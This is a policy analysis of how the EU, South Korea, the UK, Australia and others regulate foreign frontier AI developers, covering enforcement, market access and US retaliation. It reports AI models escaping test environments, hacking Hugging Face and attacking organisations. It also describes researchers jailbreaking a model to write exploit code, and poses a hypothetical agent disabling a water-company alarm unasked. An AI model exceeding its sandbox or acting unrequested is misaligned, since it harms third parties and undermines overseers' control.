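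Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two kinds of request. The first concerned security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor their models once they are on sale. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. The second went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. Some of these companies may have had more time to comply because they had only older models. Still, many companies seem to have done little about a duty that nobody could enforce for its first year.

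The harder cases began with the escapes from test environments mentioned in the first section. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In October, the AI Office asked both companies for information.

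Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some say it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That reading stretches the law, since a model that breaks into a European company's servers hasn't been offered to anyone. The Commission may have a better argument that the developers failed to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, and people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as such a failure. If the Commission wins on either argument, the EU will have extended a market-access rule to what a developer does before launch. The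 EU would still enforce that rule by threatening to exclude developers from the European market, which would have no force against a developer with no plans to sell there.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had received replies from both and was assessing them. The Commission has not yet announced a fine or withdrawn a model under these powers.

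Four months is too short to judge the system. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms, but that none of its early platform cases led to a fine in the first year. The Office is also short of people. Before enforcement began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

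### South Korea's small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users. Its strictest safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers of these models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. But Schwab and colleagues found that, of the 20 jurisdictions they compared, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

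Large foreign companies must also appoint a domestic representative. In *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026), the Korean lawyer Lee Su-kyung lists four tests, and meeting any one is enough. A company must appoint a representative if it had at least 1 trillion won in total revenue the previous year, at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year. The fourth test is whether it has been fined under a particular provision of the Act. The representative submits safety results to the government and checks that certain documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the company is responsible.

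In South Korea, the fine for not appointing a local representative is a flat 20 million won (about $13,000), however often the company breaks the rule. The fine for failing to label AI-generated content is up to 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

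Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* that by August, only Anthropic had appointed a representative and completed its filing. Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork. OpenAI hadn't finished, although a market researcher estimated that nearly 23 million of South Korea's 51 million people used ChatGPT in February (The Straits Times, *South Korea to launch free home-grown AI chatbot in 2026*).

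The companies had been discussing the law with officials since before it took effect, so their failure to file wasn't open defiance. People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that these discussions made a formal filing seem less urgent, and some companies may also have been waiting to see whether parliament would change the requirements. But South Korea is a valuable market and filing costs little, so a credible threat to sales would probably have made the companies file within weeks.

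Other Korean laws apply more pressure. The competition regulator has told Apple, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI to name representatives under consumer law by 21 January 2027, and companies that don't may face an immediate investigation (Lee, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*). From April 2027, if a foreign games company disobeys a corrective order about its representative, the culture ministry will be able to direct online services to suspend or restrict its games (Yulchon, 2026, *Korea Tightens Video Game Local Representative Regulations And Enforcement*). Parliament could write the same power into the AI law.

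### Does compliance in Europe change models elsewhere?

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it and, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, has documented it in fields including data protection and environmental standards. If the effect holds for AI, people in Kenya or Peru will benefit from European safety rules without their governments having to negotiate.

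Schwab and colleagues summarise the dispute over whether companies will follow the EU's AI rules in other countries too. Christoph argued in April 2026 that companies can vary AI compliance by market more easily than they could vary data protection. To satisfy the GDPR, they rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to maintain weaker ones for other countries. With AI, a company can build one model, which is the expensive part, and sell it everywhere, changing only the accompanying documents to give Europeans a full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the EU may eventually require changes to the models themselves.

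Iradukunda, of the ILINA Program, a research group that works on AI safety in Africa, takes the opposite view and expects signatories to end up following the Code of Practice worldwide. The Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

Iradukunda is probably right about the parts of the Code that cover work before release, and Christoph about much of what comes after. Securing a model's weights against theft protects everyone, because a thief who steals them anywhere has the whole model. Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons also has effects beyond Europe, since a developer that finds a dangerous ability before its European launch would find it hard to justify fixing the problem for Europeans alone. But filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, which can apply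 different settings in different countries. Reports and incident notices are even easier to limit to Europe.

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU can impose its AI rules on the world, mainly because other governments have too much at stake to let it. They expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation. This is a good reason to think that few governments will simply copy the EU's laws, but a weaker reason to think that a company will maintain two versions of a model.

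So far there is little direct evidence. Nearly half the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). But a company can cite a law without changing its models.

Europe's influence is also hard to separate from everyone else's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine frameworks from American states, the EU and industry, and finds that they share the same core: developers should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. California and New York now require this by law, and 20 companies promised something similar at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code was finished. If OpenAI publishes a global safety framework, the EU may therefore have had little influence on that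 decision. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A test of the Brussels effect would be whether developers start assessing those extra risks for models or features they don't sell in Europe.

Smaller states could benefit even if developers produce the paperwork only for Europe. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph proposes a standard evaluation summary stating which model version the evaluators tested, how much access they had and which hazards they examined. A regulator in Canberra or Tokyo could then ask for the same document and judge it by local standards, with almost no extra work for the developer. Without a common format, a company might have to prepare a different package for every country and would be more likely to skip the small ones.

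### News links in Canada and Australia

No smaller market has yet imposed an expensive condition on a frontier developer, so the best evidence comes from earlier disputes with online platforms. Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required the largest platforms to pay news publishers if the platforms carried links to the publishers' stories. The government estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million.

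Meta started removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August. This was legal, because the Act applied only to platforms that carried news. Google threatened to do the same, but in November it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, with increases for inflation, in return for an exemption from bargaining with publishers one by one.

Both companies faced the same law, but Meta had less to lose by dropping news. It said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it could drop news and keep nearly all its Canadian business. Google's search engine would be much worse without news. Both companies also had to think about the precedent, since other governments were considering similar laws. Meta avoided setting one by refusing to pay, while Google agreed to pay but got a fixed price.

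Australia had tried the idea first. In February 2021, as parliament was about to pass a law that could force platforms into arbitration with publishers, Facebook blocked news in the country. The block also took down health department and emergency service pages. News returned after about a week, once the government had agreed to changes. Ministers would now have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers when deciding whether to apply the law to it. Google and Facebook then signed deals worth roughly A$200 million a year, and the government never applied the arbitration rules to either company.

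The weakness of this arrangement became clear in March 2024, when Meta announced that it wouldn't renew its deals. If ministers had applied the law, Meta could have removed news again, as it had in Canada. In December 2024 the government therefore announced a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers. Platforms would owe the charge whether or not they carried news, so they couldn't avoid it by removing news.

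An AI developer can also keep its chatbot on sale in a country but hold back its newest model, or a feature that the law makes expensive to offer. To prevent this, a government would have to attach the condition to the company's whole business in the country. That would make partial withdrawal pointless but give the company a stronger reason to leave completely.

### Australia's age limit and its plans for AI

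Australia did better with its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Ten large services, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, said they would comply, although Reddit also challenged the law in court. Within about a month they had closed or restricted some 4.7 million accounts.

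Australia's limits on children's accounts set a damaging precedent for the platforms, since Denmark and Malaysia had announced similar limits before Australia's took effect. The companies complied anyway, probably because they could do it by changing how accounts worked in one country, and because leaving would have meant losing their adult users as well. A service couldn't avoid this law by removing a minor feature, the way a platform can drop news links. The platforms did close accounts, but we can't tell from the number closed how many children opened new ones.

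Some Australians now want the same approach for AI. The Lowy Institute argued in November 2026 that Australia could set conditions for AI companies to operate there, as it has for social media. The foreign minister, Penny Wong, was then preparing a speech that would make AI a major foreign policy focus, comparable to the threat from nuclear weapons. These plans are still far from becoming law, and Schwab and colleagues describe Australia's main national AI instruments as advisory.

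Australia's record with social media companies is also more mixed than the Lowy Institute's title suggests. Australia got an age limit that platforms could apply locally, but Meta walked away from its news deals, and a court refused to make X hide a video worldwide. An AI law would probably work best if it began with similarly local demands, such as age checks for chatbots or reports of incidents that affect Australians. Australia could also require the model reports that developers already prepare for the EU. Requiring a developer to retrain its model for Australia alone would be a much bigger demand. The Lowy Institute itself thinks a company could easily dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to dismiss a bloc's.

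## What a state risks by regulating: lost access and retaliation

Market-access rules work only if the developer would rather meet the conditions than leave. On 6 December 2026 the BBC asked Jonathan Reynolds, the UK's Business Secretary, whether the law should force developers to allow independent testing of their models. He said Britain could lose access to frontier models as a result, which he called "counterproductive", Nation.Cymru reported.

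### Reynolds's argument

Reynolds notes that frontier models come from abroad, first from the United States and then, after a lag, from China. He argues that if British law made testing compulsory, developers might withhold their models from Britain, which would then lose more by going without them than it gained from the rule. He would rather Britain prepare for the risks, work with partners and get more British companies involved in AI.

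Few people dispute where the models come from, but the rest of the argument depends on quantities that Reynolds didn't estimate. Let *B* be the benefit of a testing rule, *p* the probability that it makes developers withhold their models, and *L* the cost of being without them. Roughly, the rule is worth having if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, so it matters a great deal how long developers withhold the models. Suppose the benefit is £500 million and six months without the newest models would cost Britain £10 billion (both figures are invented). The rule is then worth having only if the probability is below 5%. If developers would launch only two weeks late, the cost falls to about £770 million, and the rule is worth having if the probability of a delay is below about 65%.

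Access also matters for safety. In September, Reynolds said in LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models* that Britain needs to see what others are developing to protect itself and regulate well. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A British bank that can't check its software with such a model is at a disadvantage against attackers who have something similar.

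OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices and British customers, so Parliament has developers to regulate. Reynolds is therefore less convincing when he says that proposing rules with "no one to regulate" is just as bad as having all the developers and no rules.

### Replies from the same week

The BBC's question came the day after a speech by Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence agency. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026) reports that she called on developers to allow independent testing of advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," she said, as quoted in CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

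But Metreweli didn't ask for a law. She said regulation will lag behind the technology and the world shouldn't "wait to be compelled", according to LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*. She and Reynolds therefore disagree less than the BBC's question implied, since both want testing and neither proposed making it mandatory.

Some MPs want the UK to be able to compel access to AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to get this access. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements. The MPs point out that these don't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They want a separate regulator that could require independent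 checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and block or suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

The committee accepts that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, so some of its proposals could achieve more than others. A regulator could suspend a chatbot in Britain, but it could pause a training run in California only by threatening the developer's British sales. A power to interrupt training is also much more likely to drive a developer out of the British market than a request to test a finished model.

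The MPs also think safety rules would help Britain benefit from AI. They calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trust it enough to use it. It is plausible that use depends on trust for hospitals and banks, which have a lot to lose from a bad system, but less so for consumers, many of whom started using chatbots without waiting for a safety law.

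Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, went much further that week and called for a moratorium on training AI models. He told the BBC that he expects human extinction within a few years if governments don't intervene. Anyone who agrees with him will care little if regulation delays access to the next model. But a moratorium in Britain alone would not stop the American and Chinese laboratories, and the British government is instead seeking an international agreement through its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

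### Delayed and withheld models since 2018

The best evidence on whether regulation reduces a country's access to AI models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence.

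The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, a total of 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was missing from both markets. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 cases and attributes nine to other problems, such as too little computing power or missing language support. By that estimate, regulation was the main obstacle in about 7% of 750 possible launches (375 models in two markets).

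These delays rarely affected the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, when Anthropic launched the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late. European software developers could use the model through its API from the start.

Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text models. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would release a new multimodal version of its Llama model but withhold it from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", SpaceWar reported. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies.

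Britain kept much the same data protection law after it left the EU, so the wording of the law probably doesn't explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI points to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. A government that wants to regulate without losing access should therefore care about how quickly its regulator issues guidance, as well as how strict the rules are.

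Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that the companies have built up their compliance teams and have more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators have made the privacy rules clearer.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data are too limited to show whether it did. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period studied, and enforcement began after the data ended. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned enforcement could create new barriers.

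Early evidence suggests that some developers would rather sell in Europe with incomplete paperwork than stay away. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that OpenAI had published the required summary of training content for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers' preference may change if the Commission starts imposing fines.

The study has two other weaknesses as a test of Reynolds's claim. Its public sources include the companies' own explanations, and a company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for a late product. More importantly, neither the EU nor the UK had a regulator that could block a frontier model until independent experts had tested it. The 7% figure mainly reflects how developers reacted to British privacy law, while Reynolds was describing a more intrusive rule. Still, if developers almost never kept their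 best models out of Britain over privacy, they would probably accept a short test too.

### Tariffs and visa bans

The developer's home government may retaliate even if the developer is willing to comply. Donald Trump's administration treats many foreign digital rules as attacks on American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations, and to limit exports of American technology and chips to them. The threat over chips is particularly serious for AI, because a country that loses access to American models can't easily run its own without chips.

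On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, so the tax could not have raised enough to make up for a serious trade dispute.

Brazil didn't give way to American pressure. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and Brazilian courts' orders to American social media companies. He later exempted many goods. The United States also imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the justice who had blocked X. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September anyway. By the end of the year, the United States had lifted the sanctions on Moraes and removed the extra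 tariff from coffee, beef and other foods. Trump's main complaint was about Bolsonaro, so it is hard to say how the United States would have retaliated for the blocking of X alone.

In December 2025, the EU fined X €120 million under its law on online platforms. Less than two weeks later, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI. On 23 December, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the platform law. The other four ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of trying to make American platforms censor Americans.

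The visa bans did little economic damage, but they gave officials and campaigners a personal reason to be cautious. Like noyb's attempt to have Clearview's managers prosecuted in Austria, they targeted individuals, but this time the United States was acting against Europeans. The Commission still began enforcing the AI Act against American developers the following August.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court made some of these threats harder to carry out by ruling that the emergency law Trump had used for tariffs, including those on Brazil, doesn't authorise them. Other trade laws still allow tariffs, often after an investigation. Washington could also attach new licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships as leverage. Brookings describes these as ways it might react if middle powers tried to build AI capacity together.

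### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government can also cut off access when no foreign country has provoked it. The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June was unrelated to foreign regulation.

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They are versions of the same underlying model. Fable, which has strong safeguards, was for general use, while Mythos, which has fewer, was for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

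Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, responded with a letter telling Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a licence to give foreigners access to either model and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The letter gave no reason for the restriction, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Under US export law, letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

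Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Anthropic said it had seen evidence of only a minor problem.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same task, and all of them could reproduce the exploit, including older Claude models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. If those results are right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign attackers, who could get it from other models. The order also cut off foreign companies that were using Fable for ordinary work.

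The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a nineteen-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Users in every country got the stricter version. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. In less than three weeks, Washington had obtained much of what the British MPs want Parliament to legislate for, because it could switch off Anthropic's product everywhere, including in the United States.

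Foreign governments had no say in these terms. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The European Commission said such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. Washington treated countries with strict AI laws the same as countries with none.

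### Restricted releases and Britain's testers

Developers and the US government have also limited who gets a model. GovAI lists several models that developers released in 2026 only to selected organisations, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group that the government had vetted. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default. De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the restriction lasted two weeks and that the criteria for choosing the group remained unpublished.

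Britain's experience that September complicates Reynolds's argument. The UK had no frontier AI law and had relied on cooperation, yet its AI Security Institute lost early access to some new models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House restored the institute's access in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

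Narayan said afterwards that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). The US government hasn't published its framework for reviewing models, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

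A British testing law might not have helped. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so the British government couldn't have threatened to block its sale in Britain. The law could also have delayed British access to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September. If it had banned their sale until the institute had tested them, and the White House had insisted on testing them first, British customers would have had to wait for the American tests to finish. This supports Reynolds's conclusion better than his own argument does, because a developer willing to take the British test could still have to keep its model out of Britain.

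### Which risk is larger

For a small market such as Kenya or Peru, the main risk of regulating is that developers will leave or never arrive. American retaliation is probably less likely, since these countries' rules cost American companies little unless other countries copy them. But if the US does retaliate, a country that depends on the US market can't resist for long, as Canada found.

For a large market such as the EU, retaliation is probably a bigger risk than lost access. Developers would lose a lot by staying away for good, and EU fines are large enough to get the US government's attention. The EU can threaten tariffs of its own, which gives it more protection than Canada had. It is still considerably exposed because European companies depend on American chips and cloud services.

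A large market offers little protection against an order like the one in June. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The practical defence is to have alternatives. During the shutdown, customers could still use Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, or run Chinese open-weight models, which no American order can switch off. In July, US government evaluators judged one of these, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

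European researchers disagree about what else to do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe needs capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable and proposes securing access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's plan could start sooner, but a contract with Anthropic wouldn't have overridden Lutnick's letter. The plan would therefore depend mainly on the trade threats, which few smaller states could make credibly alone.

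Britain is somewhere between Canada and the EU. It is a valuable market, and GovAI's figures suggest that developers rarely keep their best models out of it. Reynolds is probably right to worry about a law that claims power over training abroad. Requiring developers to let the institute test models before their British launch is much less risky, because the leading developers already do this voluntarily. Parliament could reduce the risk further by setting a deadline for the tests and letting a company launch on time if a foreign government has stopped it from sharing the model.

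## Rules for those who use AI inside the country

A government can avoid much of this risk by regulating the organisations that use AI instead of the developers that build it. Hospitals, banks and power companies have offices where a regulator can deliver papers, bank accounts that a court can seize, and often a licence they need to stay in business. A hospital also can't move abroad to avoid a new safety rule.

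Such rules also give developers little reason to leave. If a health regulator requires a doctor to check every discharge letter that an AI system drafts, the hospital pays for the doctor's time and the developer doesn't have to do anything. But if checking a letter takes nearly as long as writing one, the hospital will probably stop using the system, and patients would lose its benefits even though it was still on sale.

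### Why small states can enforce these rules

In 2024, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argued in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that even small jurisdictions can enforce their own rules on deployers. Training a frontier model takes extraordinary resources, but adapting one to a particular business is much like ordinary software development. They therefore expect small and medium-sized companies to have a chance to compete in AI applications, as these companies do in other business software.

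This competition would make enforcement easier. Companies that follow the rules want their competitors to follow them too, so they may sue those that don't. No small group of large companies can lobby together for lenient treatment, or outbid the regulator for most of the country's experts. Deployers may even support rules for developers, because they would get safer models and share liability with the developers when something goes wrong.

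Hacker and colleagues argue that all this depends on a diverse and competitive market of deployers, and think governments should focus first on preventing concentration. In licensed industries, that condition probably matters less than they suggest. Six banks dominate Canadian banking, but their regulator can still control them because they can't operate without its approval. The condition matters more when people use AI without a local company in between. Millions of South Koreans get ChatGPT directly from OpenAI, so a rule for Korean hospitals and banks doesn't affect most of their conversations with it.

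The three scholars also accept that deployers can't fix every risk. A bank can limit what its chatbot discusses with customers, but it can't stop the underlying model from helping someone else plan a cyberattack. For risks like this, they want smaller states to work together on international technical standards.

Even rules for deployers require regulators and courts that understand the technology. When Hacker and colleagues were writing, the EU planned to spend €46.5 million on its AI Office, and the UK had set aside €116 million for what is now its AI Security Institute. Few small states could match either. Hacker and colleagues recommend public testing tools, which would reduce costs for local businesses and could help a regulator with a small budget.

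### The rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined how 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer governed general-purpose AI as of 30 July 2026. The sample includes Japan, Canada, the UK, Brazil, India, Kenya, Peru and the EU, which they counted separately from France and Germany. They wanted every major region represented, but the languages their team could read also affected the choice, so the sample may not be typical of smaller states.

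Five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, national strategies and proposals, looking for provisions on four subjects: assessing risks serious enough to disrupt a whole sector, testing models or checking claims about them, banning particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that too, so readers could tell a country with no rule from one nobody had checked. They left out court judgments, companies' voluntary promises, and rules on defence and national security.

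Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities, so regulators usually have to wait for someone to cause harm. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

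South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks, which seems to conflict with the finding that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. This is probably because of how the researchers classified provisions. They counted a provision as an evaluation duty only if it required someone to measure or check something specific. A general duty to identify risks would count as risk assessment instead. A developer in South Korea can therefore have a legal duty to manage its model's risks without having to run any particular test.

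The 22% figure understates how much binding law deployers face. It excludes most laws that apply to all technologies, unless the text names a harm specific to general-purpose AI. For example, a banking rule about suppliers binds a bank that buys a chatbot, but usually wouldn't count. The figure also gives a section of a strategy paper the same weight as a section of a statute.

Anton Leicht, who criticizes middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier developers, thinks these states can achieve more by governing how people use models. Schwab and colleagues reply that duties on users can't simply replace duties on developers. Leicht has a good case about what one small state can enforce, but governing use leaves dangerous abilities in the model. Kenya and Nigeria are trying to do more than govern use, and are drafting some of the sample's most demanding obligations for AI providers.

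### How a regulator's demands reach the developer

A sector regulator can influence a foreign developer through the developer's customers. Banking rules are the most developed example. Regulators in the UK and the EU hold a bank responsible for work it outsources. For important services, they expect the bank to have a plan for changing supplier and a contract that lets both the bank and the regulator obtain information and carry out audits. A bank that wants to use a model to detect fraud must get those terms from the developer or from the cloud company that hosts the model, or else buy from someone else.

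One small bank has little bargaining power over OpenAI or Google, but if every bank in the country must ask for the same terms, a supplier that refuses them loses the whole industry's business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already offer special cloud contracts to financial companies because of these rules. The regulator has less influence when there are more companies between the bank and the AI developer. If a bank buys an app from a software company that reaches the model through a cloud provider, the developer may have no contract with the bank.

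Some governments therefore supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025, EU financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to finance, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the UK, the Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England and two financial regulators oversee them. The Treasury has designated five more suppliers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, but oversight covers only the services they provide to finance. If the Treasury designated a frontier developer, the regulators could ask how it would keep a bank's fraud checks running, but they would have no authority over a model it didn't supply to the financial sector.

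Health regulators can demand evidence before a product reaches patients. In the EU and the UK, software intended for diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, so its maker must show that it is safe and report serious incidents. A developer can avoid these duties by saying its general-purpose chatbot isn't meant for diagnosis, but a company that builds a diagnostic tool on the same model can't. That company therefore has a reason to ask the developer for test results and for a warning before any update. An unannounced update could change how an approved tool behaves without the toolmaker or the regulator knowing.

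A communications regulator's powers depend heavily on the type of service. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X over sexual images of real people that users had made with Grok and shared on the platform. The same developer was behind X and the standalone Grok service, but Ofcom later said it couldn't investigate the making of such images with the standalone service, because the Online Safety Act didn't cover every kind of chatbot.

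Privacy regulators can sometimes deal with developers directly, because developers collect personal data for training. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, made or promised improvements after the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, examined them. The ICO had found vague descriptions of what personal data the companies used and weak explanations of why they needed it. The improvements included revising privacy policies and providing evidence that the companies' approaches to training worked. This is more than the ICO has got from Clearview, probably because it asked much less of these developers. The changes may help people understand what happens to their data, but they do little to prevent misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

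### Failures that nobody has to report

Rules written for a particular sector require companies to report the kinds of failure that their drafters had in mind. Suppose an AI agent at a British water company turns off an alarm without being asked, and an engineer notices an hour later. The water keeps flowing. The UK's 2018 regulations for essential services require a report when an incident significantly affects the continuity of the service, so the company doesn't have to report this one. A data protection rule wouldn't require a report either, because the agent exposed no personal data.

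The same agent may be running at other water companies, and their engineers may be less attentive. If ten companies each have a small failure, the common cause could be a fault in the model, but no regulator will see the pattern unless somebody collects the cases. Schwab and colleagues found that the jurisdictions they studied had no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too minor to report. Countries had mostly borrowed their reporting rules from older laws, so a company's duties depended on what those laws covered.

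The trade association techUK wants governments to add AI to existing reporting systems instead of creating new ones. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* also notes that most infrastructure operators buy AI rather than build it, which makes the purchase decision a good time to check a system's safety. Using existing channels would save work, but a regulator would also have to change what triggers a report, or the water company still wouldn't have to report the alarm.

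Even a report from the operator may not explain much. The water company can say what the agent did, but the developer is more likely to know why, and whether the agent has done the same thing for the developer's other customers. A regulator that wants to prevent the next failure therefore also needs information from the developer.

### Britain's clause on AI suppliers

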